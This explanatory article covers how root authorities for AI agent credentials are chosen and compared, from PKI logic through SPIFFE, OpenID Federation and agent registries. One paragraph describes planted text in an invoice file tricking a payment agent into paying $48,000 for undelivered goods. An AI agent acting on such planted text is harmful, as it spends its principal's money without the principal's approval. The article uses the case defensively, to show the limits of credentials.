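# Trust anchors in the governance of AI agents: how a root authority is chosen, documented, bound to agents and replaced

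## What a trust anchor is and why trust in it must be assumed

A trust anchor is the authority at which a chain of digital signatures ends. A computer checks the signature on a message with a key. It may check that key against a second signature, and the key behind that signature against a third, but the checking eventually ends at a key that somebody decided to accept without a further signature. Web browsers, company networks and the internet's naming system all work this way.

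AI agents need trust anchors too. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that takes actions for a person or an organisation (its *principal*), such as ordering goods, moving money, calling other firms' services and handing parts of the job to other agents. A supplier whose server receives an offer of payment from such an agent gets only data, which anyone can copy or invent. The supplier can ask for a signed credential and follow the chain of signatures upward until it reaches an authority that the supplier already accepts. The *root authority* is the organisation or person that controls the secret key at the top of this chain and decides what to sign with it. A *relying party*, which may be a company, a service or another agent, checks a credential and acts on the result.

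### Keys, signatures and certificates

Digital signatures depend on two keys that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Only the private key can produce a signature, while the public key is enough to check one.

A toy version of RSA, a signature scheme from the 1970s, shows how this can work. Suppose the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. The owner first uses a public method to reduce the message to a short number, its hash, which in this example is 4. The owner then raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The recipient raises 16 to the 3rd power, divides by 33, gets the remainder 4, and compares it with the hash of the message that arrived. If somebody altered the message, the two numbers differ and the check fails. A forger can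 break this toy version immediately, because anyone who factors 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private key. Real RSA keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, and nobody has publicly shown how to factor those.

That last condition is itself an assumption, and recent events have raised doubts about it. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces an advisory in which the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency cited recent discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government and that affect some cryptography now in use. Matthew Prince, the head of the network company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that the problem extends to anything using RSA or its main rival, elliptic curves, but British officials saw "no immediate threat".

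All reasoning about chains of trust assumes that signatures can't be forged, so a relying party that accepts an anchor is also trusting that the anchor's algorithm won't be broken. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview broke HAWK-256, a candidate for a US standard that nobody had deployed. Starting from two public keys, the model recovered keys good enough to sign with in a few hours on one server. The standards agency NIST had planned to retire algorithms more slowly. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes the move from quantum-vulnerable signature algorithms to their replacements. The milestone for federal signatures is 2031, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

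An unforgeable signature shows that the signer held the private key matching a certain public key, but not who the signer was. Anyone can generate a key pair and write a bank's name next to it. Ueli Maurer (1996), in *Modelling a Public-Key Infrastructure*, called a public key useless to a recipient who cannot convince herself that it belongs to the intended person. She can check this without cryptography, for instance by phoning the owner, whose voice she knows, and comparing a short digest of the key. Or she can rely on a *certificate*, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a named subject. An organisation that issues certificates is a *certificate authority*.

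According to Maurer, a certificate helps only under two conditions. The recipient must hold the issuer's public key and be convinced that it is genuine. She must also trust the issuer to be honest and to have checked the subject's identity before signing. If she lacks the issuer's key, another issuer may have certified it, but then both conditions apply to that issuer too. Certificates linked in this way form a *chain of trust*, which software checks link by link.

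### A manufacturer's agents pay a bill

Suppose a manufacturer lets AI agents pay its bills and owes $48,000 to a supplier that also runs agents. The manufacturer has set up a root authority, R, which certifies an issuing authority, I, that issues agents' credentials day to day. Authority I certifies a purchasing agent, P, which decides what to pay. P delegates payment to a payment agent, S, by signing a credential for S's key. The supplier's invoicing agent, Q, sends bills, and releases goods once it has a payment order it can verify. Q's credential traces back to a different root, R2.

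| Signer | Subject | What the signature grants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R | I | Issuing credentials to the manufacturer's agents |
| I | P | Payments up to $60,000, valid for 24 hours |
| P | S | Payments up to $50,000, to this one supplier, valid for 1 hour |
| R2, directly or through an issuer | Q | Issuing the supplier's invoices |

P passes on part of its own authority to S, which is called *delegation*. S gets less money, fewer payees and less time than P has. Engineers call the rule behind this *attenuation*. Each step may narrow the authority it passes on but may never widen it.

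Neither root has authority over the other. Before Q can check S's payment order, the supplier has to put R's public key into its *trust store*, the list of anchors it has decided to accept. Before S can tell the supplier's real bill from a fraudster's copy, the manufacturer has to do the same with R2's public key. No signature can make either company do this, so people in the two companies have to agree on it, perhaps when they sign the supply contract.

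### Two definitions

*DNSSEC Trust Anchor Publication for the Root Zone* (Abley, Schlyter and colleagues, 2025) defines a trust anchor, for any system with a hierarchical structure, as "an authoritative entity for which trust is assumed and not derived". It adds that the common uses of the term share the basic idea that the decision to trust the entity comes from outside the system that relies on it. The document is about the Domain Name System, the directory that turns names such as example.com into network addresses. Operators sign the records in this directory, and the signatures lead up to a single root.

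The document is RFC 9718, part of the series in which internet engineers publish their specifications. The phrase "assumed and not derived" goes back to its predecessor of the same title, RFC 7958 (Abley, Schlyter and colleagues, 2016). Some encyclopedias credit the phrase to an older specification, RFC 5914, which does not contain it. RFC 9718, published in 2025, added the remark about the outside decision.

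A program that checks signed directory records needs at least one trust anchor to work, and the signing protocol gives no reason for choosing any particular one. Whoever runs the program loads the directory root's key beforehand, usually from a file that the root's managers publish. Abley and colleagues leave operators free to accept or refuse that key under any policy they like. They also observe that most operators and software vendors have accepted the managers' anchors, so for many users a vendor made the decision.

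*Trust Anchor Format* (RFC 5914; Housley, Ashmore and Wallace, 2010) describes a trust anchor as an authority represented by a public key and associated data, both of which a relying party stores. The data restrict the information or actions for which the anchor is authoritative. In the manufacturer's case, the supplier has no reason to accept R on every subject. It can store R's key with the limit that R is authoritative only for the manufacturer's agents, and then reject a certificate from R for, say, the supplier's bank, even if the signature is correct. The limit still holds if someone steals R's private key, as long as relying parties enforce it.

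### Why the chain has to stop

Suppose Q receives S's payment order while the supplier's trust store is empty. Q needs S's public key to check the order. P vouches for that key, so Q needs P's key. I vouches for P's key, and R vouches for I's. If a higher authority vouches for R's key, Q needs that authority's key and faces the same problem again. If S, P or I vouches for R's key, the reasoning is circular. However many signatures Q follows, it will never reach a key that it has reason to accept unless the supplier accepts some key without a signature.

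Root keys usually travel in a *self-signed certificate*, which the root authority signs with the private key that matches the public key in the certificate. Checking the signature shows that the certificate's maker had that private key and that nobody has changed the contents since. It doesn't show who the maker is, because a fraudster can generate a new key pair, put the manufacturer's name beside the public key, sign the certificate with the private key, and pass the same check.

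Maurer turned this argument into a small logic. In it, everything that a relying party knows or believes about keys takes one of four forms. With the supplier as the relying party, they are:

- **Aut(X)**: the supplier's copy of X's public key is authentic.
- **Trust(X, i)**: the supplier trusts X at level i. Level 1 is trust to issue certificates, level 2 is trust to recommend issuers, level 3 is trust to recommend those who recommend issuers, and so on upward.
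- **Cert(X, Y)**: the supplier holds a certificate for Y's key, apparently signed by X.
- **Rec(X, Y, i)**: the supplier holds a recommendation, apparently signed by X, that Y deserves trust at level i.

Certificates and recommendations come from other parties. The first authenticity and trust statements can come only from the supplier itself. It then extends them with two rules, where the sign ⊢ separates what the supplier must already have from what it may conclude:

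Authenticity rule: Aut(X), Trust(X, 1), Cert(X, Y) ⊢ Aut(Y)

Trust rule: Aut(X), Trust(X, i+1), Rec(X, Y, i) ⊢ Trust(Y, i)

Trust at a higher level includes trust at the lower ones. Let the supplier start with Aut(R) and Trust(R, 2), and let it have collected Cert(R, I), Rec(R, I, 1) and Cert(I, P). Three steps take it to P's key:

1. Aut(R), Trust(R, 1), Cert(R, I) ⊢ Aut(I)
2. Aut(R), Trust(R, 2), Rec(R, I, 1) ⊢ Trust(I, 1)
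3. Aut(I), Trust(I, 1), Cert(I, P) ⊢ Aut(P)

The recommendation in the middle is easy to forget, because R's certificate establishes only whose key I's key is, not that I is careful enough to certify anyone else. Working systems often put both the key's owner and the recommendation in one certificate, with a field that marks the subject as an issuer. Reaching S takes another level. The supplier must also trust P as a signer, so I must recommend P, R must recommend I as a recommender, and the supplier must begin with Trust(R, 3).

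If we delete only the supplier's two statements about R, the supplier still holds every certificate and recommendation, but it cannot apply either rule. Both rules need an authenticity statement as an input, and only the authenticity rule produces new ones, so a supplier that starts with none will never get one. The same is true of trust statements, which both rules need and only the trust rule produces. Deleting either Aut(R) or Trust(R, 2) alone would therefore be enough to stop the derivation. The self-signed certificate, written Cert(R, R) in this notation, does not help, because the authenticity rule can use it to derive Aut(R) only when Aut(R) is already among the inputs.

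Circular endorsements also fail to establish trust, as an example from Maurer shows. A user has X's genuine key but no reason to trust X. She trusts Y but lacks Y's key. X has certified Y's key, and Y has recommended X. She can't rely on X's certificate until she trusts X, which depends on Y's recommendation. But she can't verify that the recommendation came from Y until she has Y's key, which depends on X's certificate. She is right to accept neither, because a dishonest X could have forged Y's recommendation without Y's knowledge. Likewise, if a large population of AI agents all vouch for one another, an outsider who has accepted none of them in advance can derive nothing about any of them, however many signatures they exchange.

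Maurer also remarks that one could read Aut(X) as a certificate that the user has signed with her own key, which she trusts completely. On this reading, every chain begins with the relying party. The manufacturer put R at the top of its hierarchy, but R is an anchor for the supplier only because the supplier accepted it, and another supplier may reject the same key.

### How much confidence a chain can carry

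In practice few of these starting beliefs are certain, so in a second version of Maurer's model the relying party gives each starting statement a probability that it holds. The confidence in a conclusion is the probability that the statements that hold are enough to derive it. If the starting statements are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, this confidence is the product of their probabilities.

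Take some invented figures for the supplier. It is 99% sure that the key it holds is R's, it puts 98% on R deserving trust at level 2, and it gives 97% to R's recommendation of I. It treats the certificates themselves as certain. Its confidence that it has P's true key is then

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.941

which leaves about one chance in seventeen that something is wrong. S is one step further away. If I's recommendation of P also gets 97%, and the 98% for R extends to level 3, the figure for S's key drops to about 0.913. Trust, in Maurer's words, "fades out very quickly along a path of recommendations", and he expected sensible systems to use only a few levels of it.

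More signatures from I cannot raise the supplier's confidence above 0.941, because any new certificate for P would depend on the same three beliefs as the first. If R certified P directly, the supplier would not need to rely on I, and its confidence would rise to 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.970. Nothing else that R or its subordinates signed could raise it further, because every path down from R depends on the supplier's beliefs about R.

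Independent paths to a key raise confidence in it more than extra links between existing paths. In Maurer's examples, which use deliberately low numbers, a single path gives a confidence of 0.504, and adding a parallel path through an unrelated issuer raises it to 0.808. If the two issuers also certify each other and a recommendation is added between them, confidence rises only to 0.838, whereas adding a third unrelated path to the first two would raise it to 0.906. If both paths run through one shared intermediary, confidence is only 0.537, because both depend on that intermediary.

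The supplier could check P's key independently by phoning the manufacturer's finance department to compare digests of the key. Maurer mentions 0.95 as a possible ceiling on confidence in keys checked by a familiar voice, which looks generous now that software can clone voices. At 0.95, the probability that the chain and the call are both wrong is 0.059 × 0.05, so confidence in P's key rises to about 0.997. This holds only if the call is independent of the chain. If the supplier took the phone number from a directory that R's staff maintain, a corrupt or careless R could compromise both checks.

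P's credential lasts one day, though, and nobody will make that call every morning. The supplier would more likely phone once, about R's key. This would raise the figure for R's key from 0.99 to 0.9995, but the figure for P would rise only from 0.941 to about 0.950. Most of the doubt was about whether R and I do their work properly, and comparing digests is evidence only that the supplier has the right key.

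The arithmetic is exact, but its inputs are opinions. Jøsang (1999), in *An Algebra for Assessing Trust in Certification Chains*, goes further and claims that subjective trust is the only possible measure of a key's authenticity, and that qualified people assess a system while everybody else has to believe them. That may be too strong where there are records to count, such as how often an issuer has certified the wrong party, but it seems about right for a newly created root, which has no record. The multiplication remains useful even with rough inputs because it shows the supplier which belief to work on.

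### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

The supplier also relies on the program that does the checking, and much the same argument applies to it as to keys. Thompson (1984), in his Turing Award lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how a program can contain a back door that appears nowhere in its source code. Source code is the text that programmers write and read, which a compiler translates into the executable that a machine runs. The C compiler was itself written in C, so each version compiled the next.

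Thompson built the attack in three stages. He began with a program that prints its own source, to show that code can reproduce itself along with any extra code it contains. Next he showed that a compiler can retain information that its source no longer contains. To make the compiler treat the symbol \v as a vertical tab, a programmer writes the tab's numerical code, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. From then on the source can define \v simply as \v, because the existing executable supplies the 11 each time. In the last stage he combined the two techniques by making two changes to the compiler. Whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the first change made that program accept a password of his choosing. Whenever it compiled a compiler, the second inserted both changes. After compiling once, he could delete the changes from the source, and every later compiler built with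 the altered one would still carry them.

He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have chosen an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode, and that the lower the level, the harder the bug would be to find. A careful trust store may therefore not be enough for the supplier. Even if the list contains only R and auditors have read every line of the verification program, a program built with a tampered compiler may also accept an attacker's root that appears in no list or source file.

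For a long time most specialists thought that nobody could detect a successful attack of this kind. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, showed otherwise, developing an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in a few sentences in 1998. The test needs a second compiler, unrelated to the suspect one, and the source code of both the suspect compiler and its "parent", the compiler that supposedly built it. It goes like this:

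1. Compile the parent's source with the unrelated compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the suspect's source.
3. Compare the output, bit for bit, with the suspect executable.

Two different compilers will almost never produce the same executable from the same source, and the test does not require it. The program from step 1 will differ from the original parent in its machine code but should behave the same way, so its output in step 2 should be identical to the suspect. If it is, the suspect matches its source and contains nothing hidden. Wheeler proved this formally under stated assumptions and tried the test on four compilers, including the large industrial compiler GCC and a small Lisp compiler that another researcher had corrupted in Thompson's manner. The corrupted compiler failed the comparison, as expected.

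So Thompson's moral is stronger than his demonstration supports. Reading source code cannot rule out his attack, but a defender can get good evidence about code that other people wrote, though only by trusting other things. Wheeler's test requires a trusted compiler, a trusted environment to run the test in, a trusted program for the comparison, and trusted means of obtaining the files. By "trusted" he means justified confidence that none of these contains anything that would affect the result, so the trusted compiler may be slow, or even malicious in some unrelated way. A pass shows only that source and executable agree, so somebody still has to read the source.

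This applies Maurer's idea of an independent path to compilers instead of issuers. Without the test, an attacker has to corrupt only one compiler. To defeat the test, he must have planted the same subversion in every compiler and environment the defender might pick, before the defender picks. The defender can repeat the test with more compilers, or write one privately. Each repetition reduces but never eliminates the chance that everything used is corrupt in the same way. Wheeler says that passing the test with an unproven compiler is "not a mathematical proof, but more like a legal one". A relying party can ask for the same kind of evidence about a root, which is that separate sources agree on the key and would be hard to corrupt together.

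### What a valid chain supports

The word "trust" has so far covered different beliefs, and one can be true when another is false. "The supplier trusts S" may mean the supplier believes that S's key is genuine, that S has the authority to pay on the manufacturer's behalf, or that S will behave well.

A valid chain is most directly evidence that the key is genuine, because this is what Maurer's logic derives, with as much confidence as the supplier's starting beliefs allow.

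To establish authority, each signature in the example carries a grant as well as a name. If every grant stays within the one above it, the chain supports the conclusion that R authorised S to pay this supplier up to $50,000 during this hour. The company's directors and contracts determine whether R may commit the manufacturer's money. The signatures can't show this, because they would look the same even if the head of IT had set up R without telling anyone in finance.

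The chain does not show whether an agent will behave well. Even Maurer's trust statements concern only how carefully someone certifies and recommends. Suppose the goods never arrived, but somebody planted a line of text in the invoice file that S mistakes for a confirmation of delivery. S pays the $48,000. The amount is under the $50,000 limit, the payee is the right one, the one-hour limit has not passed, and Q verifies every signature from S up to R without finding a fault. The limits in S's credential restricted the amount and the payee, but they could not make S notice that the goods were missing.

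## Choosing the root authority for a system of agents

The manufacturer could appoint as R its own security team, a company that registers domain names, the operator of an industry federation, a new body created for AI agents, a named director, or the firm that made its processors. Engineers have proposed all six. The proposals differ in what a relying party must trust the root to do, how an agent gets its credential, and how many agents become suspect if the root fails. Some designers claim that agents don't need a central root.

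### The organisation's own authority

The manufacturer is the obvious candidate for root authority because it already knows which agents it runs. SPIFFE is a widely deployed standard for giving running programs, which the industry calls *workloads*, identities that other programs can check. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and the identity firm Okta, proposes using standards of this kind for AI agents. It treats agents as workloads and proposes giving each one exactly one identifier.

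SPIFFE's basic unit is the *trust domain*, a set of names backed by an issuing authority and its keys. The purchasing agent P might be named spiffe://manufacturer.example/purchasing. The authority publishes its public keys in a file called a bundle, and anyone who wants to check P's identity needs the bundle for manufacturer.example. When P starts up, a provisioning service collects evidence about it, such as which machine it is on and how it got there, compares this with company policy, and issues a credential that soon expires. Many programs still use static API keys, long-lived passwords that Kasselman and colleagues call an antipattern.

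A relying party files each bundle under the name of its trust domain, which confines each root to its own agents. Envoy's *SPIFFE Certificate Validator*, part of the documentation for a network proxy, gives an example with two domains, foo.com and envoy.com, each with its own key file. If envoy.com's authority signs a credential for a name under foo.com, the proxy checks the signature against foo.com's keys, finds no match, and rejects the credential. The supplier can enforce its limit on R the same way, by filing R's key under manufacturer.example. Sharing one root key between domains weakens this protection, and SPIFFE's designers strongly advise against it. If a company used one root for its test and production systems, a relying party that failed to check the domain name would accept a test agent in production.

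*A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) separates setting policy from signing credentials. A "trust domain authority" decides which anchors and identities the domain accepts and what may cross its boundary, while a credential issuer signs the credentials. Each domain must define its anchors, the credential types it accepts, its rules for issuing and revoking credentials, and the records it keeps of dealings with other domains. Agents reach other companies through a gateway, which checks the calling agent's delegation and exchanges the agent's token for a restricted one that the other company will accept. The framework applies policy to each interaction separately, so two agents in the same domain don't have to trust each other.

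Someone who steals R's key can impersonate the manufacturer's agents to everyone who has accepted R, but not any other company's agents. The manufacturer can respond by publishing an empty bundle, and anyone who fetches it must then reject every credential from the domain. How fast this works depends on how often relying parties fetch the bundle. The suggested interval in SPIFFE's example bundle is 28 days, but SPIFFE's designers recommend about five minutes when a bundle doesn't specify one.

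The main weakness of a company root is that every business partner has to agree to accept R, and a seller that has never heard of the manufacturer has no reason to do so.

### Domain names and public certificates

Strangers can already look up a company's domain name, and browsers check certificates for domain names through the *Web PKI*, the public system of certificate authorities that browsers and operating systems accept. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) builds on this infrastructure. In its opening example, which is close to the manufacturer's problem, a payment agent is instructed to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent and has to work out whether that agent belongs to the supplier.

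The supplier's agent Q would enter the system as follows:

1. The supplier picks a domain name for Q, say invoices.supplier.example, and a version number, and sends both to a *registration authority* with Q's public key.
2. The registration authority tests whether the supplier controls the domain, for instance by asking it to publish a particular value in the domain's records.
3. Q gets two certificates. A public certificate authority certifies the domain name, and a private one certifies the versioned name ans://v1.0.0.invoices.supplier.example.
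4. The registration authority signs a record of the registration and adds it to a *transparency log*, a public append-only record in which outsiders can spot registrations that should not exist.
5. The supplier publishes domain records that include a fingerprint of the public certificate and a pointer to the log entry.

The private certificate is necessary because industry rules forbid public authorities from certifying ans:// names. To check it, relying parties need the private authority's root key, which the ANS software installs for them. A client that runs every available check therefore relies on the public authorities, the root of the domain name system, the private authority and the log's signing key, although Courtney and colleagues describe their system as anchored to domain names.

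Clients choose how thoroughly to check an agent. At the Bronze level, a client validates the agent's public certificate. At Silver, it also compares that certificate with the fingerprint in the signed domain records. Gold adds verification of the log entry. The level describes the checks the client performed, so two clients can reach different levels with the same agent.

It is unclear whether any of this solves the opening example. Courtney and colleagues point out that the most common web certificate proves only that someone controls a domain, so a fraudster with a look-alike domain can get one. The minimum registration in ANS also tests only control of a domain, so the required steps would not stop the same fraudster from registering a fake invoicing agent and passing at Gold. The optional parts, such as a certificate whose issuer has checked the organisation or a Legal Entity Identifier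 (an international code for companies), help more. The manufacturer could also write the supplier's correct domain into the supply contract.

The version numbers have a similar limit. An operator must register a new version whenever the agent's software changes, but nobody would notice if the operator swapped the model and kept the old number. Courtney and colleagues leave that problem to future work with trusted hardware.

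A breached registration authority could register false agents, but auditors could trace the damage afterwards because each log entry identifies the server that made it. If one company runs both the registration authority and the log, an intruder there could forge entries with no independent check. As a remedy, the draft proposes publishing digests of the log on a distributed ledger that the company doesn't control. Theft of the log's signing key would cast doubt on every entry. Someone choosing a root would decide mostly on the rules for allocating names, charging fees, settling disputes and looking after the root certificate authority, but the draft leaves these to a future paper.

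### A federation operator

Agreements between pairs of companies become unmanageable as the number of companies grows. If the manufacturer and 200 suppliers all traded with one another, they would form 201 × 200 / 2 = 20,100 pairs, and each pair would have to exchange keys. If they all accepted one third party instead, each company would enrol once, for a total of 201 enrolments.

*OpenID Federation 1.1* (Hedberg, Jones and colleagues, 2026) standardises the second arrangement. A *federation operator* runs a trust anchor, mainly to issue signed statements about members, either directly or through intermediate authorities such as organisations and their departments. To join, Q would publish a signed statement about itself that names the authority above it, and that authority would publish a signed statement confirming Q's key. Software then follows such statements up to the anchor. An authority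 can attach policies that bind everyone below it, and the anchor can list which bodies may certify that a member meets a given standard.

Members trust the operator to say who belongs, and to ensure that what members publish about themselves arrives unaltered and follows the federation's rules. Hedberg and colleagues largely leave out of scope the wider question of whether a member is secure, reliable and honest. They also avoid the Web PKI, because different systems accept different certificate authorities and attackers have compromised some supposedly trustworthy certificates. Research and academic federations have used self-managed keys of this kind for over a decade. No design made for AI agents has as good a record across organisations, although the federations' record is with people and websites.

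A corrupt or compromised operator could introduce an impostor to every member. But a company can belong to several federations, so two members that share a second anchor could still verify each other through it.

### A root built for agents

Other designers would create a new authority for agents. *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (Xu, 2026), written at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, describes a system in which a *Root* service keeps the signed record of accepted agents and tools, Registrars handle applications, and Discovery nodes answer searches. A committee above the Root votes on which Registrars and Discovery nodes may operate, and its decisions are published on a blockchain.

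A Registrar or Discovery node *s* needs approval from both bodies:

InfraAuth(s) = Active(G(s)) ∧ Valid(VC(s))

Here G(s) is the committee's latest decision about the node, VC(s) is the credential that the Root issued to it, and ∧ means "and". A node needs both the committee's approval and a valid credential to operate, so either the committee or the Root can keep it out. Suppose the committee suspends a Registrar on Monday, and the Registrar's credential runs until Friday. The credential still verifies on Tuesday, but other nodes should refuse new work from its holder. Similarly, a Registrar that the committee has approved can't operate until the Root issues it a credential.

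To get Q accepted, the supplier prepares an identity document and has Q sign a challenge from a Registrar, which shows that Q holds its key. The Registrar confirms that it may handle Q's line of business, issues a registration credential and forwards everything to the Root. The Root checks everything again and signs a record containing Q's identifier, version, permitted business areas and status, along with the time and a hash of the identity document. Discovery nodes copy the record and show Q only in searches within those areas.

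The double approval applies to Registrars and Discovery nodes but not to agents. The Root makes the final decision on each agent, and the committee has no control over replacing the Root's key. Someone who stole that key could therefore sign a record for a false Q without involving the committee. Xu concedes that cryptography cannot distinguish the acts of a compromised Root or a captured committee from legitimate ones. The damage would affect the whole trust domain, since each domain has a single Root. Xu leaves links between separate Roots for later.

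Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose a single Agent Root as a global anchor in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*. Most of them work at the China Internet Network Information Center, and others are at Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Root approves registries, and each registry has a fixed suffix, so an agent belonging to abc.com is named abc.com.atiagent.cn. The Root keeps no data on individual agents, but if it withdraws approval from a registry, searches should stop returning the agents registered there.

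The prototype processed more than 19,000 registrations a second, which shows that the software can handle the load. Getting everyone to accept the same root is harder. King and colleagues cite name governance, anchor distribution and interoperability between contexts as practical obstacles to universal identity schemes, and they recommend separate namespaces with explicit agreements between them. Zhang and colleagues leave fuller governance mechanisms to future work.

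### An identified human

*Architecture for Human-Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* (Beyer, 2026) proposes starting every chain with a person who is responsible for what the agents do. The person grants an agent some authority, and the agent may pass on part of it. If anyone revokes a grant they made, every later grant that depends on it becomes invalid. Copies of an agent are legitimate only if they trace back to the same person. In the manufacturer's case, the finance director could head the chain that leads to P and S.

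But Beyer's "human identity root" is a role that isn't tied to a particular key or account. The draft defines no protocol or credential format, leaves open how to connect the role to an existing identity system, and disclaims any new central trust anchor. A credential may name the finance director, but the supplier has never met her, so somebody has to confirm that the key is hers. Whoever does so, perhaps her employer or an identity company, is the trust anchor. Naming the finance director is still valuable because it identifies the person to hold responsible.

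*xChk* (MacGuire, 2026) describes a working service that fills this gap. People enrol with any of several proofs, such as an identity-document check, an employer's login or a hardware security key. The service signs a list of the proofs that a person chooses to disclose, and each relying party decides whether they are enough. A supplier might accept an employer's login for a $500 order but also ask for a document check before relying on a $48,000 payment order. In MacGuire's design, an agent's delegation chain starts with a verified human. Each link can narrow the authority it passes on but not widen it, and revoking a link cancels every delegation below it.

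Relying parties still have to accept the service's signing key, so an attacker who controlled that key could forge proofs about anyone. The deployment is also new. The standard login tokens that outside services receive identify only humans, and agents use a separate interface. MacGuire documents one outside service that uses the login.

MacGuire objects that SPIFFE and similar systems cannot show which human operates an agent. The manufacturer can address this objection without changing its root, by recording the responsible person in the agent's credential or alongside it. King and colleagues already require credentials to identify both the agent and the principal it acts for.

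### A hardware maker

A processor maker can act as a root for a narrower claim, about which program a chip is running. The maker puts a secret key into each chip and certifies it. When an agent starts in a protected part of the chip, the chip hashes the agent's program and signs the hash. This process, called *attestation*, lets anyone who accepts the maker's root key check that a genuine chip is running that exact program.

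The chip maker doesn't know whose agent is running or how much that agent may spend. A fraudster who obtained a copy of P's program could run it on a rented machine with the same kind of chip and get an equally valid attestation. Attestation therefore works better as evidence for the issuing authority I than as a reason to make the chip maker the root. Kasselman and colleagues use it this way. The issuer may ask for a signed statement from the hardware before giving P a credential, and may ask for several independent signals where the risk is high, but they don't require attestation for every agent.

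Attestation also covers less of an AI agent than of an ordinary program. Kasselman and colleagues describe an agent as a program that repeatedly queries a language model and acts on the answers. If another company hosts the model, measuring the agent's program provides no information about the model unless the host supplies its own attestation. If someone extracts the secret keys from one family of chips, every credential that depended on evidence from those chips becomes doubtful.

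### Can agents do without a root?

*NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) presents an identity system for agents "without centralized trust roots". It runs on Nostr, a network of servers called relays that store and forward signed messages. An operator generates a key pair without asking anyone's permission and publishes signed statements about its agents. Relays can withhold these statements but can't forge them. Delegations are also signed statements. At each step in a chain of delegations, a verifier checks seven conditions, including that the recipient has no capability that the giver lacked. The verifier doesn't need to contact any authority, and checking a four-step chain took 0.062 milliseconds. When the operator revoked a delegation, the revocation typically reached all three test relays in about a third of a second.

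All this works once the verifier knows whose key it is looking at. Suppose S receives an invoice signed with a key whose published profile has the supplier's name on it. Anyone can publish such a profile. NostrAgent's remedy is to let agents vouch for one another. Each endorsement has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and S's software combines the paths of endorsements that lead to the unknown agent:

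trust = 1 − ∏ (1 − d^|p| · ∏ w)

The outer product runs over the paths *p*, the inner one multiplies the weights along each path, |p| is the number of links in the path, and *d* is a discount for each link, normally 0.5. A path of two links with full weights contributes 0.5² = 0.25, and two such paths give 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375. If both paths share the first link, they aren't independent, and the figure should be 0.5 × (1 − 0.5²) = 0.375. The formula then overstates trust by 1/16, the upper limit Larsen and Moghaddam give for such pairs. Maurer's model has the same problem with shared intermediaries and corrects for it.

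The search for paths begins at what Larsen and Moghaddam call "trust roots", which the operator configures. If the operator configures none, the search finds no paths, so the product is 1 and the score is 0. The supplier with an empty trust store was in the same position.

The choice of starting points matters because endorsements are easy to fabricate. In the tests, a ring of 20 fake identities reached a trust score of 0.998 when identities were free. When each identity cost 1,000 satoshis, five fakes still reached 0.48 for a total of 5,000 satoshis (0.00005 bitcoin), a negligible expense for a thief trying to steal $48,000.

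Larsen and Moghaddam say they also assume that operators keep their keys safe, at least one honest relay is reachable, two software libraries are correct, and the attacker has no quantum computer. They disclose a limitation they can't remove. Relays don't compare their contents, so a dishonest party could give conflicting statements to different relays, and a verifier might never find out.

Other schemes fix this by making different assumptions. KERI, an older system of user-held keys, adds witnesses who make conflicting statements detectable, so a verifier has to assume that the witnesses don't collude. ERC-8004, a proposal for registries of agents on Ethereum-type blockchains, gives everyone the same record for a fee, but its users have to assume that the blockchain's consensus holds and that the registry's code is sound. Even a perfect ledger shows only that some key claimed the supplier's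 name on a certain date. In each scheme, a relying party still has to get the link between the key and the company from somewhere else. These schemes therefore have trust anchors, if a trust anchor is an authority for which trust is assumed.

Their defenders can reply that the assumption is now local and replaceable. A verifier picks its own starting points. An operator can move to other relays without registering again, and no outside body can cancel the operator's identity. This is an advantage because if the manufacturer records the wrong key for one supplier, it endangers its own payments to that supplier, while a fault in a global Agent Root could affect everyone.

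NostrAgent's users still all depend on the same elliptic-curve signatures, so a break in those would affect them all at once. They may also end up with the same starting points, because busy companies would probably accept whatever list a vendor ships, as many users of directory software do. Users also lose any authority they could appeal to. NostrAgent protects against a stolen key by having the operator commit in advance to a successor key, but if a thief gets both keys, nobody can recover the identity.

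The table compares the six candidates and user-held keys.

| Root authority | What relying parties trust it for | How an agent enters | What a failure affects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The organisation itself | Which agents it runs and what they may do | A provisioning service checks the running program and issues a short-lived credential | Its own agents, and everyone who accepted its key |
| Domain registration authority | Control of a domain, and the declared version | Domain test, two certificates and a log entry | Every agent registered there |
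| Federation operator | Membership and the federation's rules | An authority in the federation signs a statement about it | All members, except where they share another federation |
| Root built for agents | Approved registrars or registries, and in OpenAgenet each accepted agent | Through an approved registrar or registry | The whole trust domain, or the whole world if the root is global |
| Identified human | Responsibility for the agent | A grant from the person, or from an agent below them | That person's agents, or everyone enrolled if the identity provider fails |
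| Hardware maker | That a genuine chip runs a given program | The chip signs a hash of the program | Every credential that relied on those chips |
| User-held keys | Whatever the verifier has decided about each key | The operator makes a key and publishes a signed profile | One operator if a key leaks, all users if a shared library or ledger fails |

### Where the standards stand

The two most settled specifications were not written for AI agents. SPIFFE's trust domain standard has the status "stable", and OpenID Federation 1.1 became final in May 2026. NostrAgent and Zhang and colleagues' Agent Root are prototypes.

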